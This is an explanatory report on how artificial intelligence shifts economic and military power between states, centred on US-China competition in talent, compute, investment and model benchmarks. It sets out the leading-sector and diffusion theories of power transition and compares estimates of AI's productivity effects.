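# How artificial intelligence shifts economic and strategic power among states

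## State power and the national ingredients of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which used to need human thought, such as writing programs or interpreting satellite images. International political economy, the study of how wealth and political power shape each other among states, examines how AI affects countries' positions relative to one another. Governments compete over AI because it may make a country richer, strengthen its armed forces and give it control over things that other countries cannot easily get elsewhere. The United States and China are far ahead of all other countries in developing it.

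### Power, and why gains are compared

A state has power when it can get others to do what they would otherwise refuse, or can refuse what others demand. Wealth is the base of this power because it pays for weapons, research and allies. Military force lets a state defend itself, and seize or destroy what others have, or threaten to. A state can also have power by controlling something others need, because it can threaten to stop supplying it. A step in a supply chain is called a chokepoint when the few suppliers that control it can cut others off, and even a small country can hold one. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicts that some countries will gain little from AI overall but still have leverage because they dominate one key input.

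State power is mostly comparative. An army is strong or weak only against another army, so a state may turn down a bargain that would enrich it. Suppose state A produces 100 units of output a year and state B produces 80, and a trade agreement would add 10 to A's output and 20 to B's. A would then produce 110 and B 100, so A's lead would shrink from 20 units to 10. A's relative advantage from the deal, meaning what it gains compared with its rival, is minus 10. If both spend 5 percent of output on their armed forces, A's military budget would rise from 5 to 5.5 units and B's from 4 to 5. A would be richer but, if B is hostile, less safe.

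A simple model of state A's choice to accept or refuse a deal with state B is U = a − k(b − a), where U is the deal's value to A, a and b are the two states' gains, and k is how much A minds losing ground to B. If a is 10 and b is 20, then U = 10 − 10k, so A refuses if k is greater than 1. k is close to zero between allies but can be large between states that think they may fight each other.

Even then, A need not refuse. B could hand over 5 of its 20 units, so that each side gains 15, the gap stays at 20, and k drops out of the calculation. A third state can also give A a reason to accept. If C produces 95 and has no part in the deal, A protects its lead over B by refusing, but forgoes a 10-unit gain in its lead over C. Selling advanced chips to a rival is this kind of bargain, which is partly why governments find such sales hard to decide on.

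Hegemony means that one state is strong enough to set most of the rules that others live by. A power transition occurs when a rising state overtakes the leading one in economic or military strength. In the example, a second agreement on the same terms would bring A and B level at 120, and a third would put B ahead, completing a power transition even though A would have gained from each agreement.

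AI matters more to state power than most inventions do because it is plausibly a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, keeps improving and can be used in most parts of an economy. A better torpedo, by contrast, changes little outside naval warfare. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well on large amounts of data. Training and running the model both require processing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given time. Most of them stay on their developers' servers, and customers reach them over the internet. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a foreign government can keep using it without the developer's approval.

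### What the United States and China have to work with

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that compute and access to data are replacing older measures of power such as population and army size. That is probably too strong, because AI also needs trained people, money and electricity, which are old measures of national strength.

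China has caught up with the United States in AI talent and, by some counts, moved ahead. Around 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, according to CFR. If the trend of the past ten years continues, Chinese organisations could employ more than twice as many as American ones by 2028. Segal estimates in *The AI Balance of Power* that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. That attraction seems to be fading. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, reports an 89 percent fall in the migration of AI talent to the United States. Head counts don't measure access to compute, which lets some researchers test ideas that equally able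 ones elsewhere cannot. Lists of top researchers that rely on publications also omit people whose employers keep their work secret.

Patent figures should be read with even more caution. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, which draws on the same Stanford survey, puts China's share of the world's AI patents at 74.2 percent (The Next Web's figure is 69.7). But a patent count gives a trivial filing the same weight as a basic invention, and American patents receive more than half of all citations from later patents. Even if every non-Chinese patent were American, the average American patent would have nearly three times as many citations as the average Chinese one. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since older patents have had longer to collect them, but the difference is large enough that China's share of patents can't be taken as its share of invention.

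American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. As Quartz points out, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that the Chinese figure significantly understates the country's total, because much of the money comes through guidance funds, which the state sets up to steer capital into chosen industries. CFR cites an estimate of $900 billion in Chinese government spending over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together. That sum can't be added directly to the private figure, because it covers ten years and two other technologies. If, purely for illustration, a third of it went to AI in equal yearly amounts, China's total would be about $42 billion a year, and the American lead would drop from 23 times to about 7. Adding American public money would change the ratio much less, since the Stanford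 report counts only $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants for the whole period from 2013 to 2024. The United States almost certainly spends several times as much on AI as China, but the exact multiple is unknown.

China has the advantage in electricity, generating twice as much as the United States. The International Energy Agency, in a forecast cited by CFR, expects the two countries to account for 80 percent of the growth in data centres' electricity consumption by 2030. National generation is only a rough guide, because a data centre also needs a local grid connection and chips. China is short of chips. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Because electricity is scarce in the United States and chips are scarce in China, ranking the two countries on either input alone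 would be misleading.

Data is harder to compare between the United States and China, and a national total would mean little because developers in both countries can collect the same public text from the internet. Data that outsiders can't copy might set them apart. American companies control much of the world's software and cloud infrastructure, and see how people use it. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW, which should give its firms more recordings of machines at work. It is unclear whether either kind of data will lead to better models, since companies may not have it in usable form or have permission to train on it.

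Public support affects how fast a country can build AI infrastructure. The Chinese government stages expos and robot-fighting tournaments to create enthusiasm. In the United States, worries about living costs, jobs and the environment have led some state governments to resist new data centres, and American firms have increasingly looked abroad for sites. CFR also cites an Ipsos survey in which the countries most pessimistic about AI's effect on their economies were all advanced ones and the most optimistic were emerging ones. Opinion surveys can't show how much pressure the same level of discontent would put on different governments, since an unpopular data centre is a bigger problem for an elected governor than for a Chinese provincial official.

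### Where the best models stand

Model quality is the closest thing to a direct measure of what a country's AI inputs produce. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the best Chinese models by 18 points, 65 to 47, on the Intelligence Index of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold all of the top ten places, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅). The Chinese models at 47 are MiniMax's M4, released in early December, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) from the technology site IT Home (IT之家).

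In January the same index showed a gap of only 4 points. Much of the change since then comes from a revision of the index itself. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version that gives 60 percent of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are not public. The best open-weight model on the old version, which was Chinese, trailed the leader by 3 points. On the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 12. The gap then grew by another 6 points, as American companies released stronger models and raised the top score by 7 while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

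The jump from 3 to 12 has two possible explanations. Developers may have tuned their models to public tests, on purpose or by accident, in which case the private tests exposed a gap that already existed. Or the new version may give more weight to work that American companies have concentrated on. The detailed scores give some support to both explanations. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent on a set of scientific research tasks where the best American model scored 63, but it ranked first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through a computer's command line. The private tests still seem the better guide to state power, because states want models for problems that have no published answers.

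On other measures, the two countries look nearly equal. The Stanford survey, published in spring 2026, concluded that the gap between top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". It put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, still put it at around 3 percent in October. The survey's figure came from Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In late November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, and the highest-rated Chinese model, Moonshot's older Kimi K3, had 1488. The 39-point gap is 2.6 percent of the leader's rating, almost the same as in March.

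A percentage difference in Elo ratings means very little, because adding 1,000 to every score would shrink the percentage without changing any prediction. By the standard formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), the American model's 39-point lead means voters would prefer it about 56 percent of the time, so many users would hardly notice which country's model they had for everyday questions. But Arena votes are weak evidence about tasks that take hours and that a casual user can't check.

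Chinese testers also find that American models lead on harder tasks. IT之家's *中国信通院12月大模型评测* (2026) reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in its December evaluation. MiniMax M4, in tenth place, was the only Chinese model in the top ten.

Many analysts measure the gap between American and Chinese models in time. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. In July, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat leading American models in a test of web-page coding. Axios' *China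 just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the earlier estimates as outdated, but the autumn scores suggest that its headline was premature.

A lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows. The top score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a follower seven months behind trails by about 8 points. If the leaders improved twice as fast, the same lag would mean a gap of about 16 points. Their progress may already be speeding up. In Epoch's comparison of open-weight and closed models since January 2026, a gap of 8 points has corresponded to a lag of only four months.

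All of these figures compare each country's best model, so they don't show how many strong AI companies each country has. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, any of which might produce the next surprise. The figures also leave out price, where China's usual advantage has shrunk. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at about $1 a task, while MiniMax M4 scores 47 at $1.74.

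For countries that build no frontier models, the more useful score is that of the best model they can download. In October it was 32, against 58 for the leader, because Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Späth describes two separate contests, one in which the United States and China compete for the frontier, and another in which everyone else needs only models that are good enough and can count on open ones to catch up within months. Epoch's four-month average supports that expectation, but the October scores do not, so a government planning to rely on free models should probably allow for a longer wait. Segal considers a worse case for these countries, in which AI systems speed up AI research and the followers never catch up.

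### From AI to power

AI can change the standing of states through several channels:

- Productivity: workers and firms that use AI well produce more, and the economy grows faster.
- Profits: income from selling AI goes to the countries where the sellers are, while the buyers come to depend on them.
- Chips and minerals: a state that controls an input which AI developers can't replace can withhold it.
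- Access to models: a company, or the government that has authority over it, can decide which foreigners may use the best systems.
- Military strength: armed forces can find targets, plan operations and attack computer networks faster.
- AI-driven research: a country whose AI systems help to build better ones might turn a small lead into a large one.

Developers and governments that fear falling behind in AI may cut back on safety work, and a state that expects to lose the competition may consider using force while it still can.

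## Theories of how new technology changes which states lead

### Uneven growth

Most theories of why some states overtake others begin with unequal economic growth. The political scientist Robert Gilpin set out the argument in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), and the historian Paul Kennedy applied it to five centuries of history in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). New technologies and new ways of organising work make some economies grow faster than others. The faster-growing states gain a larger share of the world's output, which pays for larger armies and navies, and they then demand territory, status and rules that reflect their new power.

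A small difference in growth rates is enough for one state to catch up with another. If states A and B again start at 100 and 80 units a year, B catches up after ln(100/80) / ln((1 + b)/(1 + a)) years, where a and b are their annual growth rates. If A grows by 2 percent a year and B by 3, B catches up in about 23 years. If B grows by 4 percent, it takes between 11 and 12 years.

Gilpin argued that a state tries to change the international order when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs, and that growth lowers those costs for a rising state. Meanwhile, the leading state's position becomes more expensive to maintain, because it pays for garrisons and allies while rivals copy the techniques that made it rich. Kennedy put more emphasis on leading states that take on more military commitments than their economies can support. Economic power doesn't automatically become military power, however.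 Japan had one of the world's largest economies by 1990 but chose to keep modest armed forces.

Several countries usually have access to the same new technology, so this account is incomplete without an explanation of why one of them grows faster from it. Political scientists have two main explanations. In leading-sector theory, the country that grows faster is the one that first invents and sells the new products, while in diffusion theory it is the one that puts the technology to the widest use.

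### Leading sectors

A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry whose early profits go mostly to the country that pioneers it. The idea draws on the product cycle, which the economist Raymond Vernon described in 1966. A firm in a rich country invents a product and makes it at home, close to its first customers, because the design still changes often and buyers will pay a high price. Profits are high only in this early part of the cycle. As the design settles and foreign demand grows, the firm exports and then opens factories abroad. Eventually competitors learn to make the product, production moves to wherever it is cheapest, and the firm's home country may end up importing it.

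Leading-sector theorists applied this cycle to states. While the pioneering country has few competitors, it sells to the world at near-monopoly prices. The profits pay for more research, the taxes pay for military strength, and the new industry's orders help its suppliers grow. Once imitators catch up, the country must pioneer another industry or lose its lead.

George Modelski and William Thompson, in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), linked bursts of innovation, each lasting about half a century, to the rise and leadership of particular states. In their account, one burst helps a country pay for victory in a major war, and another follows the war, once the country leads. Britain had cotton and iron before the end of the Napoleonic Wars and railways after them. The United States had steel, chemicals and electric power before the world wars, then cars, aircraft and electronics.

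In a 2001 article on how a leading state keeps its position, Daniel Drezner, an American scholar of international politics, argued that decentralised states are better than centralised ones at staying at the technological frontier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes his claim that great powers have historically become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

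The theory explains well why governments guard their best technology and subsidise promising industries, but it is less clear which industries count as leading sectors. Ding (2021) points out in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* that researchers have drawn up conflicting lists of the leading sectors in each period. This disagreement makes it easy to pick, in hindsight, the industries in which the winning state happened to be strong.

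A leading sector may also be too small to raise national growth much. An economy's productivity growth is roughly the average of its industries' productivity growth, weighted by each industry's share of the economy. An industry that makes up 3 percent of the economy and improves by 10 percent a year adds 0.3 percentage points to national productivity growth, while a technology that improves 60 percent of the economy by only 1 percent a year adds 0.6. A leading sector can still put a country in the lead if it grows very large, earns a great deal abroad or speeds up productivity growth in other industries.

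### Diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, builds his theory on that last possibility. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which grew out of the 2021 thesis, argues that the states that rose furthest were those that spread a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. He thinks where the technology was invented matters much less.

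Ding counts a technology as general-purpose only if it steadily improves, is widely used, and becomes more valuable as people make other inventions to go with it. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he argues that electric vehicles don't qualify, even though China's success with them attracts much attention. Advances in AI are changing electric vehicles, for example by predicting when parts need maintenance, but those in electric vehicles are not changing AI.

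The gains arrive late because they depend on accompanying inventions. The first factory owners to buy electric motors often used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, and saved little. Larger savings came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, emphasises that such gains took decades.

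| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the pioneer has few competitors | Decades later, once firms have reorganised |
| What separates winners from losers | Inventing and selling first | Adoption by ordinary firms |
| Where growth occurs | A few new industries and their suppliers | Most of the economy |
| What the country needs | Top scientists, advanced research, ways to keep secrets | Broad engineering education, technical associations |

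The two theories imply that states need different institutions because each identifies a different shortage of skills. A few hundred brilliant chemists may be enough to invent a new family of dyes, but refitting thousands of workshops takes many competent engineers, most of whom will not make important inventions. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". These institutions also carry information between the people who develop a technology and the people who use it, so that each group learns what the other needs.

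In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that his book is about how technology made Britain the most productive economy, if technology drove the country's rise. He said the book is not a complete explanation of that rise.

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tested the two theories against each other in three historical cases. For each, he examined when productivity rose, whether the gains came from inventing or adopting, and how many industries shared in them. He also considered the alternative explanations that foreign threats pushed states to modernise and that national differences in how firms, banks and workers coordinate made some economies better suited to the new technology.

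Cotton textiles were Britain's obvious leading sector between 1780 and 1840, with fast growth and large exports. But Ding finds that national productivity surged later than cotton did, which suggests that Britain's rise owed more to the slow spread of iron machinery through many trades. Britain had many mechanics who could build and repair such machines. Some of them learned at mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures for working people.

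The United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914, although it didn't dominate all the new science-based industries. Ding attributes its rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which are made so alike that any of them fits any copy of a product. Gunmakers had developed much of the technique, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars adopted it. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers of ordinary ability, who could carry such methods from one industry to the next.

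The expected power transition from the United States to Japan never happened. From 1960 to 1990, Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's, and it was especially strong in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Wellisz recalls that many American officials in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economy. Japan's productivity then stopped catching up with America's. Its productivity growth kept pace through the 1990s in industries that made information technology but, according to China Leadership Monitor's interview, fell far behind in industries that used it heavily. American universities were also training more computer scientists.

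Japan is the best evidence for diffusion theory because the two theories predict different outcomes there, and the one leading-sector theorists would have expected didn't happen. But Japan also had a property crash and a banking crisis in the 1990s. Banks kept lending to failing firms, which were most common in construction, trade and services, industries that mainly used information technology rather than producing it. Some of the gap that Ding attributes to computers may therefore come from bad loans. The American case has a similar problem because the United States also had a huge home market and plenty of coal and ore.

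Ding's book supplements its three cases, a small sample, with a statistical test across a wider set of countries. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable in the journal Asia Policy, describes the test as a check on whether the theory holds beyond the great powers. Ding found that countries with more capacity to train software engineers used computers more widely. This supports the link between skills and adoption, but it can't show that adoption changes which state leads, since most of the countries in such a sample never compete for first place. Cause could also run the other way, because a country with many computers has more reason to train programmers.

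### Dyes and chemical engineering

The chemical industry shows the difference between the two theories. On the eve of the First World War, Germany made about 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes. Murmann (2002) traced how it reached that position between 1857 and 1914. German dye firms and German organic chemistry strengthened each other, which made it increasingly hard for other countries to catch up. Leading-sector theorists would expect this of a pioneer.

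Yet Germany didn't become the world's leading economy. Dyes were a small industry, and skill in organic chemistry didn't by itself help a paper mill or an oil refinery run better. The United States developed chemical engineering, the more widely useful skill of designing and coordinating the equipment that turns a laboratory reaction into large-scale production. Training in chemistry or mechanical engineering was poor preparation for it. According to Invention & Technology's *America's High-Tech Triumph*, the discipline took shape largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Teachers there broke production down into basic operations such as distilling, filtering and drying. An engineer who understood distillation could then work with petroleum, alcohol or coal tar.

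American chemical engineering became influential mostly after 1914, when the United States had already overtaken Britain, so it can't explain the overtaking. The German case is more convincing, because Germany had a near-monopoly in a science-based industry and still failed to take the lead.

Germany's dominance in dyes made other countries dependent on it. When the British naval blockade cut off German exports during the First World War, the United States ran short of dyes while it was still neutral. American firms then entered the business, since they no longer had to compete with the Germans. A near-monopoly can thus be worth more as a means of pressure than as a source of growth, at least until customers learn to make the product themselves.

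### Objections to diffusion theory

One criticism in the Asia Policy roundtable is that economists recognise general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. Drezner accepts that Ding's distinction explains the past, but doubts that it helps a government choosing between AI and green energy today. Ding replies that researchers have ways to spot such technologies early. One method counts how many classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. This measures how widely inventors are trying to apply the technology, though many of those attempts may fail. The objection is now much weaker for AI, because it already has uses in so many fields.

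Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a related problem about institutions, which is that the explanation is circular if the only evidence that a country had good skill infrastructure is that the technology spread. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify which arrangements work best. Those that worked ranged from evening lectures in one century to computer science degrees in another, but both widened the pool of engineers. To predict anything about AI, a researcher would have to choose a measure of skills now and wait to see whether adoption follows.

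The theory mostly leaves out politics, as Drezner and colleagues also point out. New technology creates losers who may resist it, and someone has to decide to overrule them. The long delay makes this harder, because few politicians will fund something whose benefits arrive decades later. Ding's response offers the start of a political explanation. Broad adoption benefits many firms and workers a little each, so they have little reason to organise, while support for a leading sector benefits a few companies, which lobby for it. He suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to changing demands for skills, but leaves the idea for others to test. He cites the workforce programmes in America's CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as evidence that governments can sometimes invest for the long term. He adds that they can at least avoid self-defeating policies, such as turning away Chinese students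 who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

Wei and Solingen also call for more attention to the international system. A country's firms may depend on foreign platforms, technical standards or supply chains, and a leading state may let its technology spread abroad or try to stop it. The United States let much of its technology flow to China for decades, which a theory centred on domestic schools can't explain. Ding's reply barely addresses this objection, which is probably the most serious one for AI because a country can have excellent engineers and still be unable to buy the best chips.

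David Kang, a specialist in East Asia, thinks Japan is a poor guide to China. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher output per person to match America's total. China has about four times America's population, so it needs only about a quarter of America's output per person. Kang also blames Japan's stagnation on its politics and its reluctance to reform. If Japan's economy had grown 3 percent a year from 1990, it would have reached about $11 trillion by 2019 instead of $6.2 trillion, in 2010 dollars. He expects more of China than of Japan partly because, according to Ding's own book, 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from greater efficiency.

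Ding answers that size alone doesn't make a state powerful, because a populous state has to spend much of its income on its own people. He prefers a measure from the political scientist Michael Beckley, which multiplies a country's total output by its output per person. By Ding's figures, Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level in the early 1990s, and its total output at 71 percent. China's total output is now about 65 percent of the American level. He concludes that China is further behind the United States than Japan was at its peak.

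His two figures for Japan are inconsistent, however. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so output per person at 85 percent of the American level implies total output of only about 43 percent, not 71 percent. The 85 percent figure seems to adjust for local prices, while the 71 percent figure uses market exchange rates. Whether China has passed Japan's peak on Beckley's measure depends on which method is used. At market rates, China's score is about 0.65 × 0.16, or a tenth of America's, which is far below Japan's peak. With local prices, Japan's peak score was about 0.43 × 0.85, or 0.37. China's economy is then about 30 percent larger than America's, and its score is about 1.3 × 0.32, or 0.42, which would already put it above Japan's peak.

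Comparing economies at market exchange rates better shows what a country can buy abroad, while adjusting for local prices better shows how many soldiers and engineers it can pay at home. Ding's argument is stronger on productivity, where he says the gap between China and the United States is even wider. He told the think tank EIG (2024) that the challenger in earlier transitions was much closer to the leader in productivity than China is now.

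### Does rivalry speed up technology?

Gilpin, Kennedy and Ding all use technology to explain power. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad ask instead whether the distribution of power affects how fast countries adopt technology. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and established interests at home often try to keep it out. They argue that a government will overrule those interests when it fears that backwardness would expose the country to attack or coercion. They expect this fear to be more common when power is spread evenly among states.

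In their model, a government chooses s, its level of support for a new technology, to maximise 3V(s; τ) + F(s) + C(s). V is the security the country can expect, F is the effect on firms that the technology threatens, and C is the effect on consumers, who gain from it. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses a dispute. The competitiveness of the international system is τ = p/γ, where p is the chance of a dispute and γ is how widely states differ in strength. When γ is small, most possible opponents are near-equals, so a modest improvement in technology is more likely to decide who would win. A higher τ therefore makes stronger support worthwhile for the government and weakens the firms' opposition, since they also want the country to be safe.

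To test the idea, Milner and Solstad used records of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They added about 16,000 observations to an existing dataset and measured adoption as the yearly change in the logarithm of units per person. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to decline in the country that used it most, so that a country that replaced telegrams with telephones wouldn't appear technologically backward.

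To measure the distribution of power, they used a standard index that averages each state's share of the world's total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. From these shares they calculated concentration as √((Σπ² − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n)), where π is a state's share and n is the number of states. Concentration is 0 when all states have equal shares and 1 when one state has everything. For five states with shares of 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 percent, it is about 0.32, close to the historical average.

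Their main regression covers more than 82,000 observations and controls for wars, civil wars, type of government and how much nearby countries used the same technology. When concentration falls from 0.28 to 0.24, a typical shift in their data, expected adoption rises from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year, an increase of nearly a third. The effect is about 20 percent larger when the analysis excludes televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict. This is some of the better evidence for their explanation, because a general economic boom would probably have spread televisions as well.

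The large number of observations makes the result look more certain than it is. Concentration has only one value a year for the whole world, so the data contain fewer than 200 values of it, each close to the one before. A slow trend that affected both power and adoption could produce the same pattern. Milner and Solstad therefore averaged the data by year, and found that concentration alone accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in worldwide adoption. They also used Granger tests to check whether past concentration helped to predict adoption beyond what past adoption predicted. It did, with lags of up to four years, while adoption didn't help to predict concentration. Milner and Solstad also rebuilt the index without steel production and energy use, which are partly measures of technology, and got much the same result.

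Sweden's railways show how the mechanism can work. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts to build them had failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament approved large public investment in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared them to fortifications. Legislators had long known that trains could move troops, so the shift came from their greater sense of danger. By the early 1870s, the state was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on railways.

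Milner and Solstad try to explain why many countries adopt technology faster at the same time, not why one country gains on another. If fear of rivals speeds up adoption everywhere, the ranking of states may not change. Their theory and Ding's can both be right, because rivalry can give governments a reason to adopt technology while skills determine how well they do it.

Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argues that technology alters world politics and that world politics alters the pace of technological change. He adds that every new technology redistributes wealth and disrupts societies, and so creates groups with new interests. The results depend on the technology itself and on how far the public sector drives its development. His two main examples are nuclear weapons, which governments built and kept under their own control, and the internet, which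 spread mostly through private firms and users. AI has features of both, because private companies build it and sell it worldwide, but governments increasingly treat the best chips and models as strategic goods.

### What the theories predict for AI

Leading-sector theory and diffusion theory both currently favour the United States, but for different reasons. Leading-sector theorists would point to American companies' control of the best models and the resulting profits. Ding points to America's many software engineers and its companies' wider use of technology. He doubts that a party-led economy can spread AI to small and medium-sized businesses, though central direction suits projects such as high-speed rail. He notes that the Soviet Union produced important inventions but failed to spread them. In *Research*, a list of his publications with their abstracts, Ding describes China as "far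 from being" a scientific and technological superpower when diffusion counts for more than invention.

The theories imply different policies. Limits on chip exports make sense if power comes from monopolising innovation. Ding thinks they distract the United States from spreading AI through its own economy. He is right that slowing a rival does nothing for a country's own productivity, but chips are needed to use AI as well as to invent it. If a shortage keeps Chinese companies from running models on a large scale, export controls could also slow diffusion there, and Washington would then have a reason to keep them even under Ding's theory.

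China would provide a clear test of the two theories if it stayed behind at the AI frontier but used cheaper models in more of its economy. Diffusion theory predicts that China's productivity would gain on America's, while leading-sector theory predicts that the American lead would last. Milner and Solstad's findings imply that rivalry between the two countries will speed up adoption in both. The implication for other countries is less clear, because they may see less point in trying to catch up if AI concentrates power in two states. Two leaders would also find it easier to restrict supply together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology.

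All these theories are based on technologies that people had to learn to use. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. In Ding's account, engineers matter because someone has to adapt a general technology to each factory, hospital and office. If AI systems can do most of that work, a country with weak universities could rent the skills it lacks. Compute, electricity and access to the models would become the scarce resources instead. Diffusion would then depend on whoever controls the most advanced models, and the two theories would be much harder to distinguish.

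Some obstacles to adoption would remain even then. A hospital has to decide who is liable for an AI system's mistakes, and a company may have to rebuild its procedures and persuade its staff to accept them. Resistance could be stronger than it was to earlier machines, because lawyers, doctors and programmers have more political influence than handloom weavers had. Milner and Solstad's argument matters most here, because a government that fears its rivals has a reason to push such changes through.

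The speed of diffusion also affects how much a lead at the frontier is worth. Suppose AI eventually doubles a country's output, and a rival follows the same path seven months later, which is about the average lag Epoch AI found for China from 2023 to 2025. If the doubling takes 40 years, the rival's output is about 1 percent lower than the leader's throughout. If it takes five years, the gap is about 8 percent. The rival still catches up once growth from AI levels off, so to stay ahead, the leader would have to turn its temporary advantage into a more lasting one before then.

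## How AI use raises a country's growth

AI raises a country's output mainly by making existing work cheaper. The gain depends on how much of the economy's work AI affects and how much it saves on each task. Two widely quoted estimates of the gain for the United States differ by a factor of about 16, and whether AI use could change the ranking of states at all depends on which is closer to the truth.

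### Adding up savings on tasks

Economists often measure the gain from AI as a rise in total factor productivity, which is the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. A theorem by the economist Charles Hulten implies that this rise is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by cost, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects 10 percent of tasks and makes them 20 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 2 percent.

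Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this formula in 2024 and predicted very small gains. He took an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks in the US economy and assumed that using it would be profitable for just under a quarter of those within ten years, which left 4.6 percent of tasks. As he explained in Fortune (2024), early studies of generative AI pointed to an average saving of about 14 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by a saving of 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

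The profitability step removes more than three quarters of the possible gain. *AI Economics* (2026) illustrates this with a paralegal who earns $40 an hour and uses AI for a 20-minute drafting job. If AI saves five minutes, that time is worth $3.33, but setting up the tool and checking the draft could easily cost more.

Acemoglu has barely changed his 2024 estimate of how much AI will raise productivity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu still expected a gain of about 0.55 percent over a decade, with AI profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks. He expects output to rise somewhat more, by 1 to 1.5 percent. He said in 2024 that his estimate would be too low if models became able to do many more tasks or transformed scientific research. He thinks that most studies test easy, well-defined tasks, and that very large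 gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence.

Anthropic reached a much higher figure in late 2025, estimating that AI could raise annual US growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, by 1.8 percentage points. This is equivalent to about 1.1 points of total factor productivity growth and assumes that the whole US economy adopts AI within ten years. Anthropic took 100,000 conversations with Claude and had the model estimate how long a professional would need for each task, with and without its help. The tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, which appeared to save about 80 percent of that time. Anthropic then matched the tasks to occupations and weighted them by working time and wages.

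Anthropic's researchers and Acemoglu disagree mostly about how much AI saves on each task. A worker who needs 80 percent less time can do five times as much of a task, which Anthropic's researchers enter as ln 5, or 1.61. Their total gain of about 18 percent over ten years therefore implies that Claude speeds up roughly 11 percent of the economy's paid work, 2.4 times Acemoglu's 4.6 percent. The rest of the difference, a factor of nearly seven, comes from the assumed savings.

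An estimated time saving of 80 percent is probably too high for ordinary work in 2025. It leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the answer after the conversation ends, and people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. Controlled trials, many of them with older models, found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and some found that AI slowed people down. The model's estimates of working time are still somewhat informative. On a set of software tasks, their correlation with the time taken was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts.

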